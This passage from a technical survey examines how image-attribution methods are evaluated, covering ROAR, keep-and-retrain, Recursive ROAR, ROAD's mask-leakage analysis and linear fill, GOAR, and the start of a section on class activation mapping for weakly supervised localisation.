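The model $x_1 - x_3$ equals $2z$ and gets every label right. By itself $x_3$ contains nothing about $z$, but this model uses it to cancel the disturbance. If we set $x_3$ to its average of zero, the model returns $2z + 10\eta$, which has the right sign only about 56% of the time. If we drop $x_3$ and fit a new model, we can get $x_1 - x_2 = z$, which is right every time. The original model therefore depends heavily on $x_3$, even though the labels can be predicted without it.

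The same thing happens with 16 features. Least squares generally gives the 12 "uninformative" features nonzero weights because they help to cancel $\eta$. The fast fall without retraining therefore happened at least partly because the fitted model relied on those features. Calling the informative-last order the worst possible ranking assumes that a feature matters when it carries information about the label, whether or not the model uses it.

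### The main experiment

The full experiment used ResNet-50 and three collections of photographs: ImageNet (about 1.28 million training images), Birdsnap (47,386 images of birds) and Food-101 (75,750 images of dishes). Hooker and colleagues compared 18 estimators, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, each on its own, squared, and inside SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. They tested each estimator at five removal levels, then repeated the test keeping the top pixels instead of removing them. This required 180 altered copies of each collection, or 540 datasets in total, with five networks to train on each.

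The table gives accuracy (in per cent) after removing the top 90% of pixels. The methods in the last three rows are all applied on top of Integrated Gradients.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
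| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 69.77 | 64.54 | 82.90 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 29.41 | 14.93 | 27.81 |
| VarGrad | 25.25 | 16.43 | 25.15 |

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all do worse than random removal, and worse than an edge filter that doesn't use the network. In Hooker and colleagues' figures, guided backpropagation does beat random removal by 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points on all three datasets when only 10% of the pixels are removed, although they say the three methods do worse at every removal level. SmoothGrad, which averages 15 noisy copies of Integrated Gradients, scores worse than a single copy.

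SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad perform much better than the other methods. VarGrad applied to the plain gradient produces the lowest accuracy on ImageNet, 10.41%, and VarGrad applied to guided backpropagation lowers accuracy on Birdsnap to 5.20%. These gaps are far too large to be explained by differences between repeated training runs. However, the two methods' successes are not really independent, because their formulas differ only by the square of the average gradient. Hooker and colleagues found this term to be small for many images, so the two methods produce nearly the same rankings.

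Hooker and colleagues observed that these two methods seem to remove whole objects, while the others remove pixels scattered over the image. They left the question of why the two methods do so well to future work.

### Keeping the top pixels instead

The second version of the test, keep-and-retrain (KAR), keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the others with the mean, so here high accuracy is good. Hooker and colleagues found that KAR separated the methods poorly and put the results in an appendix.

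Redundancy explains much of this. Keeping a random tenth of the pixels gives 63.60% accuracy on ImageNet, and no method can be expected to beat the 76.68% for clean images, so a method can improve on random selection by only about 13 points. Many different small sets of pixels are good enough, and a method only has to find one of them. Making accuracy collapse under ROAR is much harder, because a ranking has to find nearly all the pixels that carry the information.

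The keep-and-retrain results turn out to be very useful for understanding ROAR, though. Removing the top 90% of the pixels leaves the bottom 10%, so the ROAR score at that level is also a measure of how much a network can learn from the pixels ranked lowest. Here are the two tenths side by side for Birdsnap, again with the last three methods around Integrated Gradients:

| Ranking | Accuracy from the top 10% | Accuracy from the bottom 10% |
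|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.24 | 38.12 |
| Gradient | 57.51 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 62.64 | 60.30 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.36 | 64.54 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 55.89 | 14.93 |
| VarGrad | 55.21 | 16.43 |

For the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels is almost as informative as the highest-ranked tenth, and both are far more informative than a random tenth. With SmoothGrad, a network trained on the lowest-ranked tenth comes within about two points of one trained on complete photographs. These methods therefore pick out informative pixels very well, but place them at both ends of the ranking.

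The likely reason is that all three methods return both positive and negative values, so the most negative pixels rank last. ROAR removes pixels from the top of the ranking down, so it leaves these pixels until the end. Squares and variances are never negative, so the pixels they rank last have values near zero.

An experiment by Hooker and colleagues supports this. They squared the three basic attributions before ranking, without averaging over noisy copies, so the ranking depended on size and ignored sign. All three improved, guided backpropagation by 8.43 points at the 90% level, and all three now did slightly better than random. The team concluded that the magnitude of these attributions may be far more informative than the direction. The well-known finding that popular methods are worse than random therefore mostly applies to signed rankings.

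Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, explain how the leftover negative pixels can help the new network. Suppose that handwritten 4s and 9s share a certain stroke, and that the stroke is stronger evidence for a 9. In pictures of a 9 it gets a positive attribution, so ROAR removes it. In pictures of a 4 it gets a negative attribution, because it lowers the network's score for the correct class, so ROAR leaves it in. The stroke was only a weak clue before the removal, but now any picture that still has it is a 4, and the retrained network can learn this. Cai and colleagues prove, for an idealised case, that such a shared feature carries more information about the class after the removal than before.

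Cai and colleagues also object to the verdict on keep-and-retrain. Hooker and colleagues compared signed methods with unsigned ones, so part of the wide range in ROAR scores only reflects how the methods treat negative numbers. When Cai and colleagues compared three signed methods with each other, keep-and-retrain separated them well enough. On STL-10, another collection of small photographs, accuracy after retraining on the top tenth of pixels was 60.42% for the gradient, 62.71% for SmoothGrad and 71.99% for Integrated Gradients, against 60.19% for random pixels.

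A method can score best on one version of the test and worst on the other. On Birdsnap and Food-101, SmoothGrad applied to either the gradient or Integrated Gradients has the best keep-and-retrain scores of all the methods and the worst ROAR scores.

### Later replications, and an advantage for smooth maps

Several groups repeated ROAR in the following years, mostly on CIFAR-10 to limit the compute needed for retraining. They confirmed the basic pattern and raised a new concern.

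*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2019) tested eight methods on CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap, with three training runs for each setting. The gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation again performed poorly. GradCAM, a form of class activation mapping that produces coarse, blurry maps, performed well, as did two versions of the paper's own method, which takes the gradient after deleting the internal units that matter least for the image. Only the coarser version beat GradCAM. Khakzar and colleagues suspect that the finer maps leave gaps between the marked pixels, so the retrained network can still recognise the object.

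*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports a starker contrast. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not drop for Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values) until 70% of the pixels had been removed. GradCAM and another method with smooth maps did best, slightly ahead of Zhang and colleagues' own method. They guessed that smoothness was responsible, and when they blurred their own maps to check, their score rose to the level of the top two methods.

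In that small experiment, blurring a map raised its score, even though blurring adds no information about the network and, if anything, removes detail. In the reviews that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019) published alongside Hooker and colleagues' paper, one reviewer had already suggested that ROAR may favour a "style" of map, coarse or fine, and asked for a test with a coarse method such as GradCAM. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain (2023)* later argued more generally, from theory and experiments, that attributions containing less information about the model's decisions can get better ROAR scores. It also describes a persistent bias towards blurry maps.

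Neighbouring pixels have nearly the same colour, so a network can fill in an isolated missing pixel from the pixels around it, but it can't fill in a missing head this way. Removing a given number of top-ranked pixels therefore destroys more information when they form a solid region than when they are scattered, even if the scattered pixels are exactly the ones the original network used.

This probably explains a good part of the lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since these two remove whole objects, while ignoring the sign lifts the basic methods only slightly above random. It also fits their middling keep-and-retrain scores, because a solid patch covering a tenth of the picture contains one part of a bird, while scattered pixels give a coarse view of the whole bird. But none of these experiments varied sign and smoothness separately for the same method, so we can only guess how much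 each contributes.

### A correct attribution that ROAR scores worse than random

Redundancy does more than shrink the differences between methods. It can turn a correct attribution into a failing one. Take four features with values of +1 or −1. A and B are always identical and equal to the label. C and D are coin flips that have nothing to do with it. The model is

$$f = A + 0.1\,C + 0.1\,D$$

and predicts the label from the sign of $f$. It is always right, because C and D are too weak to change the sign. It has picked up a slight dependence on them by chance, and it ignores B completely.

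For this model, the correct ranking by size is A first, then C and D, then B. To apply ROAR, we replace features with their mean of zero, train a new model that makes the best use of the remaining features, and record its accuracy. The table compares the correct ranking with a random one and with a ranking that wrongly puts B in second place.

| Order of removal | One removed | Two removed | Three removed |
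|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, D, B (correct) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random | 100% | 92% | 75% |
| A, B, C, D (wrong about B) | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The correct ranking removes B last, so the retrained model switches to B without losing accuracy. Random removal sometimes deletes both copies, which lowers accuracy and so earns a better score. The best score goes to the ranking that rates B as highly important, even though the original model never uses it.

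ROAR's central inference, from the retrained model's accuracy to the quality of the attribution, is doubtful. An attribution may be right even if accuracy does not fall, because the remaining pixels may contain the same information as the removed ones. A fall in accuracy shows that the removed pixels contained information about the label, but the explained model may have ignored some of them.

A real network would probably not ignore an exact copy of a useful feature, because ordinary training tends to spread the weight over both. But partial copies are everywhere in photographs, and as Cai and colleagues point out, nothing in machine learning theory guarantees that a trained model uses all the relevant features in proportion to their usefulness.

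Another NeurIPS reviewer raised a more practical case, in which handwritten digits have decoy pixels in the corner and a model attends only to that corner. A faithful attribution marks the corner. If ROAR removes the corner, the retrained network can still do perfectly well by reading the digit, so the faithful attribution should score worse than one that also marks the digit. People often want attributions so they can catch models that take this kind of shortcut.

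### What Hooker and colleagues reply

Hooker and colleagues discuss redundancy in the paper. Their main answer is to measure accuracy at several removal levels. Accuracy should then drop sharply when the last of a set of redundant features is removed, as in the 16-feature data. This works if the attribution ranks the copies close together. In the four-feature example, the attribution ranks them at opposite ends, and accuracy drops only once every feature has been removed.

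They also write that ROAR is unsuitable for models that ignore some features altogether, such as a very simple decision tree that uses only one of two equivalent features. For such a model, even a random ranking can appear to beat the best possible one. Either blanking out the ignored features before retraining or recomputing the attributions after each round fixes this. They believe deep networks do not need this precaution because every feature can contribute to the prediction.

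However, a feature that can contribute may still contribute almost nothing. Anyone can read off which features a small decision tree ignores, but nobody can do this for ResNet-50. Finding those features is the job of the attribution method that the test is meant to evaluate.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, took up the suggestion to recompute attributions and applied it to text. Their example is a short film review: "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a model bases its prediction on "great", a faithful attribution ranks that word highly. But a new model trained with "great" masked can make the same prediction from "liked". Their method, Recursive ROAR, masks the top-ranked tenth of the words, retrains the model, computes new attributions for the retrained model, masks the next tenth, and so on. Once a retrained model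 relies on "liked", a faithful method will rank that word highly, and it will be masked in the next round.

Madsen and colleagues also returned to the 16-feature data, using the weights of a fitted linear model as the attribution. Hooker and colleagues had instead used removal orders fixed in advance. The weights describe the model exactly, but ordinary ROAR gave them a worse curve than the ideal order. With recursive ROAR, their curve matched the ideal one.

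None of the four attribution methods was consistently best across eight text datasets and two kinds of model, and the results depended on both the task and the model. Redundancy made a visible difference on a dataset of long, repetitive medical records, where the gradient came out as faithful only under the recursive version of the test. Integrated Gradients took about 50 times as much computation as the gradient, and its results rarely justified the extra computation.

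In the four-feature example, Recursive ROAR would improve the correct attribution's score. After A is removed, the new model uses B, the new attribution marks B, and accuracy falls to 50% in the second round. But the ranking that was wrong about B from the start would still get the same score. From the second round on, the attributions also explain models other than the original one, so the result describes how a method behaves across a series of models rather than scoring one attribution of one model.

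### The retrained model is a different model

The reviewer who gave the decoy example objected more broadly that ROAR does not test whether an attribution map is faithful to the model it came from. People use attribution maps to learn how an existing model makes its decisions, but ROAR trains many new models and measures those instead.

Hooker and colleagues answer that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't drop, they argue, either the pixels were uninformative to the original model and the low score is deserved, or the remaining pixels carried the same information, which testing different removal levels should reveal.

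How convincing this is depends on how similar two networks with the same architecture and training data are. They may well rely on largely the same features, in which case a drop in accuracy after retraining is reasonable evidence about the original network. Another reviewer proposed testing this directly by training two networks that differ only in their random starting weights and checking whether their attributions agree. If agreement were low, it would be hard to say which network a ROAR score describes.

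Even a good ROAR score directly shows only that the removed pixels were informative in the data, which need not mean that the original model used them. Suppose someone outlines the bird in every Birdsnap photograph without looking at a network, and ranks the pixels inside the outline first. Removing those pixels would take away nearly everything that distinguishes one species from another, so ROAR would probably give the outlines an excellent score, leaving aside what a network could learn from the shape of the hole. The same outlines would serve equally well as the "explanation" of any bird classifier, including one that uses only the background.

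ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label remains available to a newly trained network after the top-ranked pixels are removed. That may be the right measure for a biologist who wants to know which parts of a bird distinguish its species. But it is only indirect evidence about any particular model. This limitation is hard to avoid because, without retraining, a model's accuracy could fall simply because images with missing pixels are unfamiliar to it.

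### The cost, and some cheaper versions

Each point on a ROAR curve requires computing attributions for the whole training set, then training a network from scratch several times. Khakzar and colleagues left out ImageNet for this reason. Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it explicitly controls for unfamiliar inputs, but they note that the computation required has limited it to small experiments.

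One way to reduce the computation is to train a single network that can cope with missing pixels and use it for every attribution method. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR) (2024)* describes a variant called Eval-X that does this by masking each pixel with a probability of 50% during training. However, these gaps are random, and an attribution method may produce gaps with quite different shapes.

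Cai and colleagues adjust only the last layer of the original network, which turns the internal features into class scores. They keep the top-ranked pixels, use a tenth of the training data and a tenth of the training time, and report a hundredfold speed-up over keep-and-retrain. Freezing the other layers also makes the score depend more on the network under study, which partly answers the reviewer's objection. On handwritten digits, the adjusted network reached 96.47% accuracy with the top tenth of pixels ranked by Integrated Gradients, compared with 32.87% with a random tenth.

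Their evidence that this version is better deserves some caution. They expected on theoretical grounds that Integrated Gradients would beat SmoothGrad and that SmoothGrad would beat the gradient, and they treat getting this order as evidence that their test works. But if theory could settle the order, there would be little need for a test. They also fill removed pixels with the reference value of Integrated Gradients, which can favour that method, as it does in deletion tests.

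On ImageNet, the expected order did not hold for one of their two networks, a transformer called Swin, where Integrated Gradients did no better than random. Cai and colleagues blame the method itself, pointing to functions such as $(x_1 - x_2)^2$. With a reference of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns zero to both features at (1, 1), although changing either one would change the output. They may be right, since applying SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients, which averages over many slightly different paths, did better on the same network.

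## ROAD: class information in the shape of the removed region

Retraining a network on altered images makes such images familiar to it, but the network can also learn from the alteration. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed that a retrained network can often predict the class from the positions of the missing pixels. They proposed a way of filling in those pixels that hides the gaps, and found that it also makes retraining largely unnecessary. They call the resulting test ROAD (Remove and Debias).

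### Reading the class from the gap

Suppose a network classifies images by whether an object is on the left or the right side. A good attribution method marks the object, so ROAR replaces the object with the average colour. Every altered image now has a flat patch on the side where the object was, and a network retrained on these images can learn to predict the class from the position of the patch. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives a bad score to an attribution that marked the right pixels.

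The same leak can help a worthless attribution when the tester removes the least relevant pixels first, because high accuracy then counts in its favour. Rong and colleagues imagine an attribution that ranks pixels so that they are removed from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other, whatever the image shows. A retrained network can tell the class from where the pixels are missing, so the attribution gets the best possible score.

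### Separating the pixels from the mask

Rong and colleagues separate two sources of information: the colours of the remaining pixels, and the mask, which records which pixels the tester removed. They measure both with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information limits the best possible classifier's accuracy to a range. With two equally common classes, learning the class provides 1 bit, and if an image contains half a bit about its class, that accuracy is between 75% and 89%.

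Write $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask and $x'$ for the altered image. $I(C; M)$ is the information that the mask provides about the class, and $I(C; M \mid x')$ is what the mask adds for somebody who already has the altered image. We can count the information in $x'$ and $M$ together by starting with either one and adding the other, and the total must be the same:

$$I(C; M) + I(C; x' \mid M) = I(C; x') + I(C; M \mid x')$$

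Rearranging gives Rong and colleagues' identity:

$$\underbrace{I(C; x')}_{\text{outcome}} = \underbrace{I(C; x' \mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C; M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C; M \mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

The outcome limits how accurate a retrained network can be, and so determines the ROAR score, but the tester wants to measure only the feature information.

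If a constant fill gives all removed pixels one colour that hardly occurs elsewhere, anybody can reconstruct the mask from the altered image. Seeing the mask as well adds nothing, so the mitigator is zero and the mask information counts in full. The table shows this for the left-or-right example, assuming that the attribution removes the whole object and that the background is unrelated to the class. A perfect fill would continue the background so well that nobody could find the removed region.

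| Fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Outcome | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 100% |
| Perfect | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% |

Rong and colleagues therefore look for a fill that reveals as little as possible about the mask. They can't require the altered image to reveal nothing about it, because the image and the mask usually both depend on the class and so share some information.

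### How much the masks give away

To measure the leak in practice, Rong and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and eight attribution methods: Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, each on its own and inside SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. They trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, without pixel colours. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, compared with about 85% for the same architecture on the full images.

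They also trained a small network to identify the filled pixels in images with a constant fill, and it made almost no mistakes. A retrained classifier should therefore be able to recover the mask easily, which means the mitigator is close to zero.

A mask that follows the outline of a horse shows the horse's shape, which probably explains part of the 80%. High accuracy from the masks therefore does not mean that the attribution is bad, and may even mean that it traces the object well. ROAR nevertheless counts the shape as information that the attribution failed to remove.

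The leak can be worse if the tester computes attributions for the true label, because the label then influences which pixels stay. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that the top-ranked features can in this case predict the label better than the complete input does, and that this cannot happen with methods that ignore the label. Those methods can still leak the outline of an object, since the complete image already shows it.

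### A fill computed from the neighbours

Rong and colleagues' solution, noisy linear imputation, estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

The weights add up to 1, and direct neighbours count twice as much as diagonal ones because they are closer. On CIFAR-10, a pixel's correlation is 0.89 with a direct neighbour and 0.82 with a diagonal one. If a neighbour is missing too, its value becomes another unknown. Each missing pixel gives one equation, and a computer solves them all together. This is fast even for large gaps because each equation involves at most nine pixels.

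Take an image that is white (1) on the left and black (0) on the right, and remove two adjacent pixels on either side of the edge, $p$ from the white half and $q$ from the black half. The equations are

$$p = \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{6}\,q, \qquad q = \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{6}\,p$$

and the solution is $p = 5/7$ and $q = 2/7$. The edge is still there but softer. The last step adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, since a network could otherwise recognise filled pixels by checking whether they equal the weighted average of their neighbours.

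The network that detects filled pixels made far more mistakes with this fill, and even more when a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of image generator, filled the gaps. But the GAN added false details, such as new markings on a dog, and produced artefacts when most of the image was missing. It also needed its own training and tuning, so Rong and colleagues recommend the linear fill.

### Effects on the rankings and the cost

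If leakage distorts the rankings, hiding the mask should make different versions of the test agree better. Rong and colleagues ranked the eight attribution methods with each version, then computed the rank correlation between versions (0 means no relation). They used CIFAR-10 and Food-101, the latter being one of the three datasets that Hooker and colleagues used for ROAR.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, constant | CIFAR-10, linear | Food-101, constant | Food-101, linear |
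|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| MoRF and LeRF, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The two bottom rows support skipping the retraining. Under the linear fill, the methods on both datasets rank in much the same order with the original network as with retrained ones. Scoring Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 for ROAR. Keeping the original network also avoids the objection that ROAR evaluates a different model from the one the attribution explains.

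The evidence that the two removal orders agree is weaker. ROAD is the version without retraining, and on Food-101 its two orders produced unrelated rankings, whereas filling with a constant value had given a correlation of 0.32. Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease and note that the Food-101 curves are so close together that small differences can change the ranking. Their explanation may well be right, but it also means ROAD could barely separate the methods on these larger photographs.

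Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage might cause much of the disagreement between the orders, but their own GAN results make this less certain. The GAN fill hid the mask best, yet on CIFAR-10 the correlation between the orders was only 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without. Artefacts in the fill may explain the low correlations, but hiding the mask is evidently not enough to make the orders agree. Rong and colleagues also note that the orders may not need to agree completely, since a method could be particularly good at finding irrelevant pixels.

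### SmoothGrad goes from worst to best

The most striking change on CIFAR-10 was in the rank of SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients. Under ROAR, it ranked last of the four versions of Integrated Gradients, behind the plain version, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared. With the linear fill and retraining, it ranked first, followed by the plain version, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. The order was the same when the least relevant pixels were removed first.

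The table shows the accuracy (in per cent) after removing half of the pixels as ranked by SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients.

| Removal order and network | Constant fill | Linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF, retrained network | 74.95 | 67.52 |
| MoRF, original network | 14.67 | 45.63 |
| LeRF, retrained network | 81.34 | 81.31 |
| LeRF, original network | 57.59 | 80.97 |

In the first row, the linear fill gives lower accuracy than the constant fill, even though only the linear fill restores some of the missing content. The retrained network was probably using the shape of the gaps that the constant fill leaves visible. In the second row, with the linear fill, the original network is 22 points less accurate than the retrained one, so these images are still somewhat unfamiliar to it. Skipping retraining preserves the ranking of the methods much better than it preserves accuracy.

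Cai and colleagues argued instead that SmoothGrad scores poorly on ROAR because pixels with negative attributions stay in the image and reveal the class. But both fills leave the same pixels in, so their colours alone can't explain the jump from last place to first. The two explanations do overlap, because in the example of the 4s and 9s, the shared stroke reveals the class by being missing from every 9, which is also a pattern of missing pixels.

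The reversal does not directly apply to Hooker and colleagues' results. Even with ROAR's constant fill, plain Integrated Gradients beat SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad on CIFAR-10's small images, the opposite of the result on the larger photographs. The fill changes ROAR's ranking considerably but does not reverse it, since the retrained MoRF rankings under the two fills have a correlation of 0.48 on Food-101 and 0.68 on CIFAR-10.

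With a constant fill, leakage can only add information, so in ROAR it makes attributions look worse, never better. Leakage therefore does not explain the very low accuracies for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad on ImageNet, and these methods did remove most of the information about the class. The high accuracies are harder to interpret, because they may come from the pixels a method left in or from the shape of the gaps. SmoothGrad's poor ROAR score is thus weak evidence that it is unfaithful.

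### What a better fill leaves unsolved

A fill computed from the remaining pixels can restore what the tester removed, as the diffusion model does when it repaints the snow behind a husky, so a correct attribution can fail the test even without retraining. A retrained network can learn to infer missing pixels from their neighbours, and ROAD's linear fill does this in advance for the original network. This may be one reason ROAD agrees so well with retraining.

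The linear fill also restores an isolated pixel almost perfectly but can only fill a large gap with a smooth blend. We should therefore expect ROAD, like ROAR, to favour attributions that mark solid regions. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* measures the effect of shape by comparing two kinds of random removal on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. Retrained networks reached 70.99% accuracy when ROAR removed half of each image as scattered pixels, but only 28.15% when it removed half as a single randomly placed rectangle.

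The same paper compared blurred and original versions of nine kinds of attribution map on three datasets at three removal levels, all with retrained networks. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of the 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Some differences were small, and the comparisons are not independent, but ROAD's fill clearly did not remove the advantage of blurry maps.

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) also objects to the fill itself, because ROAD still puts real pixel values into the gaps and nothing guarantees that they have a neutral effect on the prediction. Cai and colleagues add that a test may be unfair to a method if the fill differs from that method's reference input. A matching fill gives the method an advantage, so no choice seems neutral. A review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), reports that scores from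 popular metrics, including ROAD, are inconsistent across models, datasets and even training epochs.

### GOAR: shifting the image instead of removing pixels

The linear fill works only for images, because the columns in a table of loan applications have no neighbours to average. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* describes a test for both images and tables and criticises ROAR and ROAD for removing individual pixels at all.

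One criticism of these tests is that they can give different attributions the same score. Suppose two images from different classes differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and hardly at all in the third. The attribution (1, 2, 0) matches these differences, while (2, 1, 0) swaps the first two. Either of the first two pixels is enough to distinguish the images, so accuracy falls only after both are removed, and the two attributions get the same score.

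The other criticism is that the score depends on the coordinates used to describe the images. If one axis runs directly between the same two images, they differ in only one coordinate, and removing that coordinate makes them indistinguishable.

GOAR treats the whole attribution as a direction:

1. Subtract the attribution from the image, scaled to a chosen strength.
2. Add a little noise and let a diffusion model clean up the result, so that it looks like a normal image again.
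3. Train a new network on the shifted images.
4. Repeat with greater strengths, and count how many images a network has misclassified at least once.

The count is cumulative because a large shift can move an image past the point where the classes overlap and make it recognisable again. The second step is there to prevent leakage. Without it, the retrained network learned to recognise traces of the subtracted attribution, so every attribution method scored worse than a random direction. Cai and colleagues object that a generative model gives the tester less control over what the test removes.

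In a test with artificial data, 64 features each average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 0.3. The GOAR paper started from the network's gradient, which points in the direction that separates the classes, and added increasing amounts of noise. GOAR's scores got worse with more noise, while ROAR and ROAD gave every version the same score. Their scores didn't change because a single feature is enough to classify about 97% of the cases and four are enough for over 99.9%, so accuracy can't fall much until nearly all the features are removed.

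But all 64 features are equally important here, so a test of rankings should give every ranking the same score. GOAR instead measures whether an attribution points in the right direction. The paper accepts that removing pixels can be reasonable if the aim is to rank them.

The GOAR team also used OpenXAI, a benchmark that takes the coefficients of a simple model, such as a logistic regression, as the correct attribution. Across three tabular datasets and six measures of agreement, GOAR's scores correlated positively with the benchmark in all 18 cases (0.15 to 1.00), while ROAR's correlated negatively in all 18.

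This is weaker support for GOAR than it appears, because the two tests share an assumption. The shortest way to change a linear model's prediction is to move the input in the direction of the coefficients, so GOAR should give higher scores to attributions that resemble the coefficients. OpenXAI defines the coefficients as the correct attribution. In the rent example, both tests would score the coefficients above coefficient times value, although either attribution is defensible. The gradient and SmoothGrad consistently did best in GOAR's experiments on real data, which fits this pattern.

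The GOAR team's experiments also count against ROAD. On CIFAR-10 and two collections of small greyscale images, every attribution method scored worse than random under both ROAR and ROAD, although the team retrained the networks for both tests.

### ROAD in recent papers

Researchers now mostly use ROAD as an additional check on a new attribution method. They often report a single score, the symmetric relevance gain (LeRF minus MoRF), computed with the linear fill.

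Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, tested ROAD with three deliberately useless maps: random values, a map that is 0.5 almost everywhere, and one that is 1 almost everywhere. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, ROAD gave all three low scores. Average drop, a widely used score that multiplies the photograph by the map, rated the 0.5 map about as highly as real attributions. ROAD gives that map a low score because it uses only the order of the pixels, and a nearly constant map has no meaningful order. For the same reason, ROAD cannot distinguish a map that concentrates nearly all its weight on a few pixels from one that spreads it out, if both rank the pixels identically.

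Choosing ROAD over ordinary deletion and insertion can still change a method's rank a great deal. Kim and colleagues scored ten methods on ImageNet both ways, and their own variant of Integrated Gradients came first on all three networks each time. But SAMP, another variant of Integrated Gradients, fell from third under insertion minus deletion to eighth under ROAD on ResNet-18, and from fifth to last on VGG16. Kim and colleagues say they ran ROAD with a "fixed imputer", which probably means that they used the same noisy fill for every method, since they also mention the random noise in the fill. It could instead mean a constant fill, which would defeat the purpose of the test.

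*H-Sets* (2026) reports only MoRF results, citing Rong and colleagues for the claim that both orders give the same results. Their correlations of 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and −0.03 on Food-101 do not support this. In *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026), however, both orders ranked nine methods identically on satellite images of burn scars, with the paper's own method first. The methods in second to sixth place were only 0.009 apart under LeRF, less than the reported variability of about 0.010, so the agreement on their exact order may be partly luck. The paper's own method leads the runner-up by 0.028 under LeRF and 0.013 under MoRF, both more than the reported variability.

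## Weakly supervised object localisation: the 2020 re-evaluation

A tester can also score an attribution map without removing pixels, by comparing it with a box or outline that a person drew around the object. This approach comes from weakly supervised object localisation (WSOL), a computer vision task in which a network learns only from labels such as "duck" and must then find the duck. Training without boxes saves the expense of drawing them by hand. Papers reported steady progress on WSOL from 2016 to 2019, but most of it disappeared when a team compared the methods under equal conditions. Even when a map finds the object, that doesn't show that the map is faithful to the network.

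### From a score map to a box

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation mapping (CAM), which most later WSOL methods build on. The last convolutional layer of the paper's networks produces 1,024 grids of numbers, typically 14 by 14. Each grid shows where in the image one visual pattern occurs, such as a beak or a patch of fur. For each class, the network averages each grid over its positions, multiplies each average by that class's weight for the grid, and adds up the results.

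Write $f_k(x,y)$ for the value of grid $k$ at position $(x,y)$, $w_k^c$ for the weight of grid $k$ for class $c$, and $N$ for the number of positions. The class score is

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y) \right) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y), \qquad M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

Swapping the two sums gives the map $M_c$, which shows how much each position contributes to the class score. Getting from the map to a box takes four more steps:

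1. Enlarge the map to the size of the image.
2. Rescale it so that the highest value is 1.
3. Keep the pixels at or above a threshold $\tau$. Zhou and colleagues used 0.2.
4. Draw the tightest box around the largest connected group of these pixels.

CAM tends to highlight the parts that best distinguish a class. In Zhou and colleagues' examples, it highlights the heads of a hen and a briard, a French sheepdog. A box around the head leaves out the dog's body, so most later methods are designed to spread the map over the rest of the animal.

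The rule for drawing boxes also has a large effect on the score. Zhou and colleagues allowed five guesses per ImageNet photograph, each a class and a box, and counted an error if none was right. CAM had an error rate of 42.9%, compared with 46.4% for boxes drawn from gradient maps. The CAM error rate fell to 37.1% when they used the same maps but submitted a tight and a loose box for each of the two most likely classes and a loose box for the third. They had adopted this rule because it helped on the validation images.

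### Measuring the box

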